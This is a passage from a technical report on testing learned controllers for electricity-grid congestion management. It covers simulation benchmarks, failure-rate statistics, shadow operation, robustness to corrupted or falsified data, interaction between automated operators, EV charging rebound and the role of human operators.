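The best argument for learning is that other ways of choosing switching actions can be slow or miss useful options. Chevalier and colleagues report that finding the optimal switching plan for their wildfire problem takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus network. A fixed shortlist of topologies avoids this search but may leave out the one configuration that would help. One-step simulation is fast but ignores later steps. In the Dutch example, an agent cleared overloads through a sequence of changes that a step-by-step controller could not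 find.

A system operator can use this strength without giving the policy the final decision. Dogoulis and Cordy's method includes a network that ranks tens of thousands of actions by predicted overload and keeps the best 512. A conventional program could run the full N-1 simulation on those and choose among them. If the ranking is poor, the program may miss a good remedy and fall back on a more expensive one, but it won't carry out an action that failed the simulation. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes another combination, in which a network predicts the solution to an optimisation problem and a repair step adjusts it until it satisfies every constraint. The repair step enforces only the constraints that engineers wrote into the problem.

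For case A, the sensible baseline is therefore redispatch optimisation with a fixed shortlist of topologies, subject to the same check and fallback as a learned policy. A learned policy is worth the extra assurance work only if it clearly beats that baseline. For case B, the baseline can be a one-line rule that divides the available power equally among the cars that are charging, so 100 cars would each get the full 7 kW and 200 would each get 3.5 kW. This rule cannot oscillate as the on-off controller did, and the company can explain it to any customer. A learned controller might do better by predicting which cars will leave first, but a conventional scheduler has the same information if drivers enter their departure times.

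## Testing the function in simulation and alongside operators

A system operator can't try out a learned policy on the live grid to see whether it beats the conventional baseline and stays within its limit on dangerous proposals. As Viebahn and colleagues point out, nobody can rebuild a grid in a laboratory or take one out of service to test it as a whole. Testers therefore begin in simulation, which can cover a year of operation in hours, and move towards the control room, where testing runs in real time.

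| Test, in order | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios held back from training | Whether the policy copes with days it has not seen, and how it compares with other controllers | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| The same scenarios with forced line outages | Whether it can recover from a sudden loss | How often such losses happen |
| Replay of historical days | How it handles real demand, weather and faults | Conditions that have not occurred yet |
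| Operator training simulator | Whether it works with control-room software, alarms and people | A failure rate, because the hours are too few |
| Shadow operation: live data, no power to act | How its choices compare with the operators' on today's grid | How the real grid would have responded |

### Grid2Op and the competitions

Most published tests of agents like the one in case A use Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. At each step, usually five minutes, the agent receives the loading of every line, the voltages, the current topology, and timers showing how long it must wait before changing a line or substation again. In the 2023 competition, it also had access to the expected state of the grid over the next hour, according to Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024).

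The agent can then do nothing, switch a line, rearrange the connections in a substation or, in some versions, change generation. Grid2Op calculates the resulting flows using existing power-system simulators (Kelly, 2021, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*), then moves to the next values of demand and generation. Lines that stay overloaded can trip and push their power onto other lines.

An episode ends in failure when the grid collapses. Losing the last connection to a single load or generator can be enough, as de Mol, Barbieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*. An overload or a breach of the N-1 criterion does not end the episode by itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore report overloads separately from survival. In the earlier three-line example, an agent could allow a flow of 290 MW where only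 200 MW is secure and still receive a full score, provided no line tripped.

RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 with a grid of 14 substations. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) announced that the competitions would move to 118 substations and add redispatch. The 2020 competition had two tracks. In one, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the mix of power stations differed from that in training. In 2021, agents also had to state how confident they were in their actions. Viebahn and colleagues reported that by 2022 even the best agents were failing more than 30% of the test scenarios.

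The 2022 competition scored an agent 0 if it did as well as one that never acts, and 80 if it completed every episode. A score of 100 also required minimal energy losses and operating costs. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent that averaged 44.4 on the competition's test scenarios, the highest average among the agents compared.

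### A score of 98.43% on a small grid

Scores on the 14-substation grid are much higher. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) used 1,004 episodes and held back a tenth for testing. Each episode covers 28 days in 8,064 five-minute steps.

Taking no action kept the grid running for 10.5% of the steps on average. The best reinforcement-learning baseline without look-ahead search reached 91.80%, and the best search-based agent reached 98.43%. The weakest learned agent kept the grid running for only 1.1% of the steps, or about seven hours, so a badly trained policy performed far worse than taking no action.

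The best agent acts when the most heavily loaded line exceeds 98% of its limit. It then simulates up to 250 possible continuations, much as a chess program does, and favours the one in which the grid survives longest. Learning may have contributed less than the search. In a separate comparison, an agent using search without learned guidance kept the grid running for 7,220 steps, and one using search with a learned policy kept it running for 7,250.

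Zetto and colleagues calculated both top scores by taking the highest point of each training run and averaging over four runs. If they picked those peaks using the held-out episodes, the episodes were no longer an independent test. De Mol and colleagues avoid this problem by using 70% of their scenarios for training, 10% for tracking progress and 20% for a final test.

Zetto and colleagues give average survival, not the number of failed episodes, but a rough conversion is possible. The following arithmetic is not theirs. Suppose a share *p* of episodes fails, and failures fall evenly within the 28 days. A failed episode then loses half its steps on average, so

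*p* / 2 = 1.57%, which gives *p* ≈ 3.1%

This is one failure in 32 episodes, or one in about 2.4 simulated years. By the same calculation, the 91.80% baseline fails about once every five or six months.

The published spread of results suggests a worse figure for the best agent. It lost 127 steps per episode on average, with a standard deviation of 515. Whatever the timing of the failures, these two numbers require

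*p* ≥ 127² / (127² + 515²) ≈ 5.7%

Taken at face value, that is at least one failure every 16 months or so, with most of them late in the episode.

Even the more favourable estimate is about 40 times the illustrative target of one loss of supply in 100 years. But neither estimate should be used for a real grid. They could be too optimistic, because Zetto and colleagues describe no forced outages, and an agent that waits until a line reaches 98% can leave the grid insecure for weeks without penalty. They could also be too pessimistic, because this agent could only change the topology, while an operator who ran out of switching options would turn to redispatch.

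### Larger grids and forced outages

The next table shows how survival changes with grid size and forced outages. The figures are averages, except those from Hassouna and colleagues, which are medians. The scenarios differ between sources, so the most reliable comparison is between the two rows from de Mol and colleagues.

| Grid and source | Test conditions | Controller | Steps survived | Doing nothing |
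|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, de Mol and colleagues | No forced outages | Simulates every action one step ahead | 96% | 18% |
| 14 substations, de Mol and colleagues | Forced outages | Simulates every action one step ahead | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| 36 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy | Planned maintenance, no forced outages; five test weeks | Learned policy with risk ranking | 88% | not given |
| 118 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy | Forced outages of up to three lines at once; five test weeks | Specialised agent, switching only | 36% | not given |
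| 2022 competition grid, Hassouna and colleagues | 52 test weeks, each with 20 random seeds | Learned ranking with N-1 simulation | 64% | 11% |

Forced outages reduced the one-step controller's survival from 96% to 7.7% on a grid of the same size. Some of the agents that de Mol and colleagues trained did better under those conditions, but a high score without outages is weak evidence of how a controller will perform with them.

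Grid size also affects performance. The *RL2Grid* benchmark (2025) ran the same standard learning algorithms on several grids, and the best survival rate fell from 0.99 with 14 buses to 0.29 with 36 and 0.19 with 118.

Some collapses in simulation happen whatever the agent does. Hassouna and colleagues left one line out of their N-1 simulation because earlier research had found that losing it always brings down the grid within three steps. A real system operator would have to run the grid so that no such line existed. A test report should therefore separate unavoidable failures from those that a permitted action could have prevented.

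### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose a function fails at an average rate of λ per year and its failures are independent of one another. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). If the true rate were so high that a clean test had only a 5% chance of happening, then

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *T* years without a failure. It takes three failure-free years to show a rate below one failure a year, and 300 to show a rate below one in 100 years. The table applies the formula to test sets of the sizes already mentioned, assuming an agent passed every episode.

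| Test set | Time covered | What a perfect result would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five one-week episodes | 35 days | Fewer than 31 failures a year |
| 101 episodes of 28 days | 7.7 years | Less than one failure in 2.6 years |
| 1,004 episodes of 28 days | 77 years | Less than one failure in 26 years |

So even a perfect score on the episodes that Zetto and colleagues held back would fall far short of the 100-year target. Rerunning those episodes would not help, because a policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way would give no new information.

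A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A policy that makes one dangerous proposal every ten years on average is ten times better than a target of one a year, but it still has a 26% chance of making at least one during a three-year test. Testers can allow for this by deciding in advance to accept one failure, but they then need 4.7 years of testing to support the same claim.

Without the earlier division of the risk into one dangerous proposal a year from the policy and one miss in 100 by the runtime check, testing would take about 300 failure-free years. With it, testing the policy takes three failure-free years. Testers can feed the check dangerous actions on purpose, and about 300 in a row without a miss are enough. If each claim is established at 95% confidence, there is at least 90% confidence that both are true. However, the two rates can be multiplied only if the policy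 and the check fail independently, so the test actions must include cases in which both receive the same wrong measurement.

The main difficulty in simulating 300 years of operation is finding conditions that are realistic and varied enough, and a simulator that responds to them as the real grid would. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Three hundred years is about 31.5 million five-minute steps. If a full N-1 check takes 0.19 seconds per step, the estimate used earlier for 118 substations, the simulation would take about 69 days on one processor, or 17 hours on 100.

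### What the simulator must match

Simulated hours count as evidence about a real grid only if someone has compared the simulator with that grid. Testers should first compare calculated and measured flows on ordinary days. Because a model can match those flows and still be wrong about what happens when a coupler opens, they should also test it against past switching actions and line trips. For each one, they should load the grid state from just before the event into the simulator, apply the change and compare the predicted flows with the measurements that followed.

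Simulator errors of a few per cent can hide an overload. If the simulator understates a line's loading by 3%, a line it shows at 98% is really at about 101%. An agent that waits for 98% would then act too late every time, but the simulation would show no overload. Testers can use the errors from past switching to set a margin, for example by making the agent and the check treat 95% as the limit.

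The kind of grid model also matters. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, warns that modelling errors can hide violations that need action. It also notes that transmission operators often set limits using one kind of model and look for violations using another. Planning studies typically use a bus-branch model, which combines connected equipment in a substation into a single point, while real-time tools typically use a node-breaker model, which represents the individual switches. An agent that opens couplers needs a node-breaker model, or at least a reliable translation between the two. Otherwise it may learn splits that the actual switches can't produce.

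The simulator needs to include realistic delays and failures in the operating process as well as the physics. Measurements arrive late, switches sometimes fail to move, and a colleague may take ten minutes to answer the telephone. If every simulated order succeeds immediately, the test cannot show whether the six-minute limit in the specification for case A would be met in practice. System operators can take these delays and failure rates from their own logs.

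The scenarios also have to occur in realistic proportions. Viebahn and colleagues recommend keeping test data as close to reality as possible, while letting training data be richer and somewhat different. Extra storms in the training data may improve the policy. They are also useful in a test, but the testers have to correct for them when calculating a yearly rate.

### Rare events, a changing grid and retraining

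Most of a simulated year consists of ordinary days that test little. If dangerous proposals occur only in the 100 most stressed hours of each year, a tester can simulate just those hours, which reduces 300 years of simulation to 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years. This reduction depends on knowing in advance which hours are dangerous. A test of a learned policy should still include some apparently easy hours, because the policy may make mistakes in conditions that people consider easy.

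In principle, the tester can correct for the extra storms by multiplying the yearly number of occurrences of each type of condition by the probability of failure in that condition, then adding the results. If one kind of storm comes twice a year and the policy fails in 10% of simulated cases, that kind of storm contributes 0.2 failures a year. Competition results can't be used in this way without further information. *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (Marot, 2020) presented test scenarios that the organisers had picked to be easy, medium or hard, so the share of failures reflects their selection as well as the agents' ability.

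The frequencies of the rarest events are uncertain. A system operator with 20 years of records may have seen a particular double outage once or never. Engineers can still simulate the outage to see whether the policy handles it, but they can't derive a reliable yearly rate from the result.

Changes to the grid, such as a new line or solar farm, make earlier test results less relevant. Viebahn and colleagues describe transferring an agent from one grid to another as an open research problem. A system operator should therefore repeat the simulated tests on the updated model before a new line enters service, and treat earlier years of shadow operation as evidence about the old grid.

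Retraining is a more abrupt change. De Mol and colleagues trained one type of agent several times, using the same method and grid but different random starting points, and the results fell into two groups, one far better than the other. A good result for one trained version therefore doesn't show that the next will perform well, so testers have to test the exact set of weights that will run.

If developers retrain a policy every month, no version can accumulate three years of shadow operation. Developers can rerun the simulations overnight for each version, but if they keep choosing the version that does best on the same held-out episodes, they gradually fit the policy to the test. An independent team should keep some scenarios to itself, report only whether a version passes or fails, and replace those scenarios from time to time.

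### Historical days and the training simulator

Replay tests the function on past days, with their actual combination of weather, demand and maintenance. But the records show the grid after operators had dealt with its problems. If an operator cut a wind farm's output by 40 MW at noon to relieve congestion, the recorded output is already 40 MW lower and the congestion is gone. To recreate the original problem, testers have to restore the output that would have been available without the cut and undo the operator's switching.

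Replay requires good archives. Viebahn and colleagues advise system operators to start storing measurements, grid models, security analyses, market results and weather data before they know exactly what they will need. Ten years of replay without a failure could at best show that the failure rate is below 0.3 a year, and the oldest data may come from a grid with hardly any solar power.

In an operator training simulator, the function is tested with the control room's software and staff for the first time. Testers can check whether its alarms appear, whether the veto works within two minutes and whether the operator can send the prepared fallback order in the time left. Faults in these steps don't show up in Grid2Op, where the agent operates the grid alone.

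Training simulators were built for people, and Cassiadoro and colleagues describe limits that also affect tests of an AI system alongside operators. The simulator's model takes a lot of effort to maintain, and most exercises require trainees to follow a fixed scenario. A learned policy may choose a switching action that the scenario's author never considered, and the simulator then has to calculate the consequences instead of playing the next scripted event. Test hours are also scarce because people have to take part in real time. Twenty sessions of four hours, all without a failure, would show only that the failure rate is below about 330 a year. The sessions are for finding design faults, and a single one is enough to reveal a veto button that doesn't work.

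### Scoring shadow operation

In shadow operation, the function receives live data and records what it would do while operators run the grid as usual. The operators should not see its proposals during the trial, because they may follow them, and their agreement with the function would then be little evidence that the proposals were sound.

The share of decisions on which the function and the operators agree is a poor measure of the function's performance. Operators usually take no action, so even a crashed program might agree with them 99% of the time. When both do act, two different actions may be equally good, or the operator's may be the worse one.

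Testers can run every proposal, including each proposal to do nothing, through a full N-1 simulation of the grid at that moment. They do not need to know what would have happened next, because a proposal that fails the simulation is dangerous whether or not a line trips afterwards. Three years of shadow operation without a dangerous proposal would therefore support the target of one a year, as long as the system's version stayed the same and the measurements were right.

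To find out whether a different choice would have been better, testers have to reconstruct a day that never happened:

1. Save the state of the grid and the forecasts at the moment of the decision.
2. After the day is over, collect the demand, available generation and outages that actually occurred.
3. Simulate the rest of the day twice with these values, once with the operator's action and once with the function's.
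4. Compare the simulation of the operator's action with the real measurements, to estimate the simulator's error.
5. Compare the two simulations with each other, and record the case as undecided if they differ by less than that error.

Suppose the operator ordered redispatch and the busiest line peaked at 90% of its limit. A simulation of the same order gives 92%, an error of two percentage points. If the simulated peak with the function's switching action is 85%, the action was probably better than redispatch. A peak of 91% would be too close to 92% to count as an improvement, given the simulation's error. The testers also simulate the list of single outages for both versions of the day, because a lower peak is no improvement if the grid could no longer withstand a fault.

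The method works fairly well for switching, because opening a coupler does not change how much wind blows or how much electricity people use. Redispatch needs a correction, since the recorded generation already reflects the operator's redispatch orders. An outage may need one too. If a line tripped because the operator's choice overloaded it, the trip doesn't belong in the simulation of the function's choice.

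Once the function and the operator choose different actions, the simulated grid diverges from the real one. If they differ at five o'clock, the function's live proposal at six is based on the grid that the operator's action produced, which may differ greatly from the grid that the function's own action would have produced. The simulation therefore has to rerun the function from the simulated state for each later decision.

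A function that waits while a line approaches its limit can score well through luck, if the wind happens to drop. Testers can correct for this by going back to the forecast at the time and simulating, say, 1,000 ways the day could have developed from there. If waiting led to an overload in 200 of them, it was a bad decision, even though it turned out well on the day. Viebahn and colleagues argue that an average is not enough for critical infrastructure, and describe a measure that covers only the worst part of the distribution. The tester could use the average overload in the worst 50 of the 1,000 cases.

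The error estimate, though, comes from actions that operators chose, mostly familiar ones for which the model has been corrected over years. A learned policy is most valuable when it finds an unfamiliar topology, where the simulator's error is unknown. Operators can reduce this uncertainty by trying some of the proposed topologies on a quiet day and measuring the flows. Experienced operators can also review cases where the policy and the operator disagreed, without being told which choice was the policy's.

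Case B is harder to reconstruct because drivers and their cars react. If the controller had reduced the power of 100 chargers by 3.5 kW each for an hour, the cars would have been short of 350 kWh and would have tried to draw it later, perhaps causing a second peak. The recorded load does not show this reaction, so the distribution company needs measurements from occasions when it did limit chargers before it can simulate the effect with any confidence.

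Shadow operation can also hide oscillation. If the distribution company tested the earlier on-off charger controller this way, its commands would never reach the chargers, so an overload would still be there at the next reading. The controller would propose "off" every time and appear steady. The fault appears only when each decision changes the next measurement, so testers have to look for it in a simulation where the load responds to the controller's commands.

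## Testing against attacks, bad data and other automated operators

Most tests run a single decision function on a simulated grid, with accurate measurements and no other software reacting to its actions. A function can pass all of these tests and still fail when a meter sends a wrong value, an attacker falsifies the data, or a neighbouring operator's agent responds to the same overload.

### Missing, late and wrong measurements

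Control rooms already have some defence against bad data. State-estimation software compares measurements with one another and with the grid model, and flags values that don't fit. If the measurement for a line shows no power while those from the equipment at both ends show 100 MW, the error is easy to detect. Small errors and late readings are harder to detect.

Late readings can cause an overload even if each was correct when taken. In the earlier evening example, a line's loading rose by two percentage points every five minutes and the only remedy took 30 minutes, so the agent had to order it at 88%. If readings arrive ten minutes late, the line is already at 92% when the agent's reading is 88%, and the loading reaches 104% before relief starts. To allow for the delay, the agent would have to order the remedy at a reading of 84%.

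In case B, the controller starts with less information. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) describes a controller that observes only part of the grid, receives noisy readings and relies on a model with inaccurate parameters, such as cable impedances. A test should vary all three. A wrong impedance is easy to miss because the controller can miscalculate the effect of its actions even when every reading is accurate.

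These weaknesses can also be remedied without retraining the policy. In simulations reported in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), correcting a noisy estimate of demand kept the grid running substantially longer under the same policy.

### What falsified data did to one agent

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a trained congestion agent on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. They altered only the data the agent received, not the simulated grid, so any extra damage came from the agent's decisions. They averaged the results over 35 episodes of up to 28 days each.

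The test used three kinds of disturbance. Random faults imitated failing equipment by making individual values drop to zero or become inaccurate for about half an hour. The second kind made changes of at most 10% at every step, which earlier research had found state estimation could not detect. The third was a learned attacker, a program trained to do the most harm by choosing when and how to interfere.

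Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness by how well the agent performs while its data is wrong. They compare its performance on wrong and clean data by total reward, reward per action and the number of steps before the grid collapses. They also count how many decisions change and score how similar each new action is to the original. They measure resilience by how the agent's performance declines and recovers, including how long each phase lasts, the lowest reward reached, and the area between the reward curves with and without interference.

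| Disturbance | Performance compared with clean data | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the changed actions to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one at each step | Survival about 95% | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random faults, a new one at every step | Below 90% on reward, survival or both | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Small changes at every step | Reward and survival above 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 |
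| Learned attacker | Reward, survival and reward per action all below 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The learned attacker changed only about 5% of decisions, yet the grid survived for less than a third of its usual time. The heaviest random faults changed over 3% of decisions and did far less damage. The share of decisions changed is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the damage depends heavily on which decisions change and when. Random faults also made the agent take more actions to earn the same reward, an effect that survival time does not capture.

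The resilience results are harder to interpret. A typical decline lasted 35 to 40 hours under every disturbance, and the learned attacker caused fewer declines per 1,000 steps than random faults did. The attacker was the most destructive disturbance, yet it looks the mildest by this count, probably because a collapse ends the episode and prevents any later declines. A test report should therefore give survival first and describe recovery only for the episodes the grid survived.

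These results are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed on a real grid. The attacker could practise against the agent in the simulator used for the test, and some of its false values were extreme enough that an ordinary plausibility check might have caught them. The test also had no operator or runtime check to stop a bad action. On the other hand, even with 95% survival, the grid could have failed to meet the N-1 criterion for many hours. Tjhay and colleagues set no pass mark and leave thresholds to future work.

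A system operator can set the pass mark for attacks by specifying how much falsified data the function must withstand, such as all the readings from any one substation. Engineers can estimate how often storms and meter faults occur, but an attacker can wait for the most stressed hour of the year, so a yearly failure rate can't be the pass mark for attacks.

### When more companies use AI

Several automated systems on the same grid can also interfere with one another. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, simulates this with a game-theory model. The "operators" in the model are power generators and load aggregators, which buy electricity for groups of consumers. RAND's article for general readers calls them "grid operators", but they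 are not the system operators that run transmission or distribution grids.

Each player chooses how much power to produce or consume. The model measures overall performance as

welfare = benefits of consumption − cost of generation − λ × |consumption + losses − generation|

where λ is a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. At each step, the simulation randomly cuts some players off from communication and picks one player to reconsider its choice. That player selects action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is its own payoff and *T* determines how strongly it favours the best option. Poor actions keep a small chance of selection.

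Tapia and colleagues gave some players one of four AI advantages: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communication, or a stronger tendency to pick the best action. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination of advantage and adoption level, about 1,400 in all.

Only the wider choice of actions caused a decline. Players with this advantage could consider every possible output, while the others considered only outputs close to their current one. With one or three AI-enabled players of each type, welfare rose towards its maximum and stayed there. With six, ten or twelve of each type, a growing number of runs fell to a much worse state and did not recover. The paper gives no exact threshold and is inconsistent about whether one of the stable cases had three or six players of each type.

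The decline happened because a player with every option available can occasionally make a very large mistake. The next player may be unable to correct it, or may add a mistake of its own. Players with few options limited the damage because their mistakes were small. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-enabled players to small changes as well, welfare settled at about −970,000. This was much better than the −4.5 million of the bad outcome but worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with few AI-enabled players.

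The model therefore represents AI only as a wide choice of actions with some randomness, and a trained policy that always picks its highest-rated action would behave differently. The paper has not had formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. They also left out line limits and cascading failures, so the results do not show whether more AI would cause more overloads.

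Transmission operators that already coordinate remedial actions should be less vulnerable to this kind of decline. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to move several players at once could restore performance, and joint planning between system operators partly serves this purpose. Agreed plans also make it less likely that one operator will make a large change without its neighbours knowing.

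But day-ahead coordination does not cover decisions that agents make within minutes of a fault. Suppose a line between two operators' areas is rated at 100 MW and carries 70 MW. After a storm, each operator's agent orders redispatch in its own area, and each order adds 20 MW to the shared line. Each runtime check treats the neighbour's grid as unchanged, predicts 90 MW and approves the order. With both orders in effect, the line carries 110 MW.

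The operators could prevent this by dividing the spare 30 MW in advance, allowing each agent to add up to 15 MW. The line would then never exceed 100 MW, but the rule would block a 20 MW order that would have been safe on its own. Alternatively, the agents could take turns, with the second waiting for measurements that include the first one's action. This uses the capacity better but takes up part of the few minutes available after a fault.

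### When 1,000 chargers start at once

Case B is closer to RAND's model because many devices or aggregators change their consumption independently. Distribution grids normally rely on customers not all using their full power at the same time. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), a review of 44 studies with new simulations, describes a Norwegian model in which 100 cars on a flat price drew about 20% of their combined charging power at the peak. At that rate, 1,000 chargers of 7 kW would draw 1.4 MW at the peak.

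Suppose these chargers share a feeder (the cable that supplies a district) that has 4 MW of spare capacity. The controller holds them all back during the evening peak to relieve an overload, then lifts the limit. If every car still needs charging, they all start together and draw 7 MW, which overloads the feeder again by 3 MW.

Staggered release avoids this if the starts are far enough apart. If *N* cars each draw power *P* for *D* hours, and their starts are spread evenly over *W* hours, the peak is about

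*N* × *P* × *D* / *W*, as long as *W* is at least *D*

If each car needs one hour of charging and the starts are spread over two hours, about 500 cars charge at any time and draw 3.5 MW. With random start times, that number typically varies by about 16 in either direction, so it would very rarely exceed the 571 the feeder can supply.

A short delay would not be enough. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to apply a random delay of up to ten minutes by default, and to be capable of delays of up to 30 minutes. In the example, a ten-minute delay slows the increase to 0.7 MW a minute, but the 4 MW still runs out in under six minutes because no car finishes charging before the last one starts. According to myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*, a manufacturer's guide, the ten-minute delay does not apply to chargers providing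 demand response, so a case B controller would have to stagger their start times itself.

A field trial in Alberta, reported in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024), showed the same effect with real drivers. The researchers randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. The first received a discount for charging off-peak, mainly overnight. In the second, software scheduled the cars to charge in sequence. The third was a control. Few of the cars shared a real transformer, so the researchers analysed them in sets of ten, treating each set as if it shared one.

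The discount reduced overloads at peak times by about 70% but increased off-peak overloads by 133%, and the new night-time peak was worse than the old evening one. Sequenced charging reduced peak overloads by about 66% without a significant change off-peak. Compared with the control group, the highest demand on a transformer averaged 24% more with the discount and 17% less with sequenced charging. The drivers' responses were real, but the transformers and their limits were artificial, so these percentages don't predict overloads on a particular street. Hirth also cites hourly meter data from a real substation in Denmark, where 76% of overloads fell in the cheap night hours, with load up to 50% above the transformer's rating.

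Hirth argues that most studies exaggerate this problem. They assume that electricity prices stay the same however many cars respond to them, but millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would raise the price and shift some charging to other times. In his simulation of German neighbourhoods where half the households have cars that charge when electricity is cheapest, the local peak rose by 260% when prices did not respond to charging but only 5% when they did, after adjusting for higher consumption. The smaller figure assumes that retailers correctly anticipate how their customers will respond, and Hirth acknowledges anecdotal evidence that they do not yet do so.

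His argument applies to national price signals but not to a local controller's commands. Releasing 1,000 chargers on one feeder hardly affects the national price, so the market would not spread them out. In his own results, when only a quarter of local grids had so many of these cars, the peak in those grids rose by 78% even with responsive prices.

### Failures that several operators share

Of the 38 simulation studies in Hirth's review, 34 treated prices as fixed. If he is right that this is a modelling error, dozens of apparently independent results share it. System operators could also end up sharing an error if they train and test their agents in the same simulator. If Grid2Op, for example, misrepresents how a switch or relay behaves, every agent trained there may learn the same mistake, and tests in Grid2Op would not reveal it.

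A shared vendor model greatly increases the chance of simultaneous failures. Suppose three neighbouring operators each use an agent that fails to act once in every 100 times it is needed, and a storm requires all three to act. If their failures are independent, all three fail in one storm in a million. If 5% of each agent's failures come from a flaw that all three share and that appears in the same conditions, all three fail in about

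0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of storms, or one in 2,000

This is 500 times as often, although each operator's own test results look the same. An attacker can also gain more when the agents are identical, because a method that works against one copy is likely to work against the others.

A shared forecast can cause problems even when the agents are different. Suppose three operators rely on the same weather service, which overestimates wind power for the evening. All three then need extra generation in the same hour. Each may have planned to call on the same 300 MW hydro plant, and each plan would have passed when simulated on its own.

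A small failure of this kind occurred in the Alberta trial when Tesla's systems blocked repeated requests from the charging software. The software lost its connection, and nine cars in the sequenced group dropped out. The cars belonged to different households but all depended on one company's interface. In case B, a similar problem could cut the controller off from thousands of chargers at once.

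Using different vendors reduces the number of shared faults but makes joint testing harder, because different agents may react to each other in ways that neither vendor has seen. Different products may still rely on the same training data or weather forecast. Making the safeguards independent first is probably more useful. For example, neighbouring operators could use the same agent but get their runtime checks and fallback orders from different suppliers.

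### Tests for corrupted data, neighbouring agents and mass release

Testers can start the corrupted-data tests by removing or distorting one measurement at a time, much as N-1 analysis removes one line at a time. They should then corrupt all the readings from one substation together, since these often travel over the same communication link, and add realistic delays. They should run each case twice, once with only the agent's data corrupted and once with the runtime check receiving the same corrupted data.

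Testers should judge every action against the true state of the simulated grid. A reasonable pass mark is that, with any single faulty measurement, the function either keeps the grid within the N-1 criterion or hands over to the fallback. The test also needs a limit on unnecessary handovers, because a function that hands over whenever a reading is missing is of little use. Testing each measurement fault separately takes a manageable amount of computing time. With 500 measurements and the earlier estimate of 0.19 seconds for a full N-1 check on 118 substations, it takes about 95 seconds per grid situation, or 26 hours for 1,000 situations on one processor.

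To test how agents interact, neighbouring system operators have to simulate their grids together. Each agent should receive only the data it would have in practice, with the usual delay in data from neighbouring grids. Testers can start with one automated operator and add the others one by one to see whether performance declines. The scenarios should include faults near a border, with the agents acting simultaneously and in different orders. Companies that don't want to share their agents can run them on their own computers and exchange only proposed actions and the resulting flows. The operators have to repeat the test whenever one of them retrains its agent.

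Flexible devices also need a limit on how many may start at once, enforced by the devices or by a program separate from the controller. On the example feeder, a limit of 500 chargers leaves room for 71 that do not follow their instructions. Testers should check the limit when communication returns after a failure and when power returns after an outage, since either can make every device start together. The company should also limit how many devices receive a software update at once. If it updates 10,000 chargers in batches of 500 and checks each batch before continuing, a faulty update can shift 3.5 MW instead of 70 MW.

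## Deciding what the human operator still does

Even thorough testing will miss some faults, and most proposals for congestion management rely on an operator to catch them. To do this, the operator needs enough time to judge the proposed action, information that doesn't come from the AI tool, the skill to find a better action, and the authority to refuse. If any of these is missing, requiring the operator's approval mostly delays the action.

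### When a person is a real safeguard

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) calculates the last time to decide on an action as the deadline minus the action's lead time. In the illustrative specification for case A, an overloaded line becomes dangerous ten minutes after the fault, and the agent has six minutes to complete its switching. If the operator's prepared order to cut generation takes three minutes to work, the operator must send it by minute seven. An operator who learns at minute six that the switching has failed therefore has one minute to respond.

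People need much longer than that to work out a remedy. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) timed one participant on seven simulated grid problems. Each took about five to ten minutes on the first run without a recommendation. Judging a finished proposal should be quicker, but the two-minute veto in case A probably leaves time only to spot a plain mistake, such as operating a switch beside a maintenance crew at work.

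Independent information is hard to secure because control-room tools feed data to one another. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight operators over two half-shifts in a TenneT control room and spoke with four of them. During one event, a line's loading rose to 110% of its limit while the forecast showed no congestion, and the operator had to compare several systems by hand to find out why. GridOptions, TenneT's recommendation tool, takes its data from the forecasting software, so it would presumably have missed the overload too. Operators cross-checked systems this way when they had time, but under pressure they sometimes watched only the display of line loadings.

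A human operator adds much more protection if they don't have to rely on the same measurements as the runtime check. In the earlier risk calculation, with wrong measurements behind 10% of the policy's dangerous proposals, one dangerous action got past the runtime check about every nine years. Suppose an operator then catches half of the dangerous actions they are able to recognize. If the operator can detect the wrong measurements, for instance by telephoning the substation, the rate falls to one every 18 years. If the operator relies on the same wrong measurements, it falls only to one every 9.6 years, because most of the remaining dangerous actions look correct on the screen.

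A skilled operator can outperform the tool, but confidence can also lead an operator to do worse than it. In one scenario in Wenskovitch and colleagues' study, the participant found a complete solution in a trial simulation, then left out a step on the simulated live grid because they were sure fewer actions would be enough. Some equipment ended up outside its limits.

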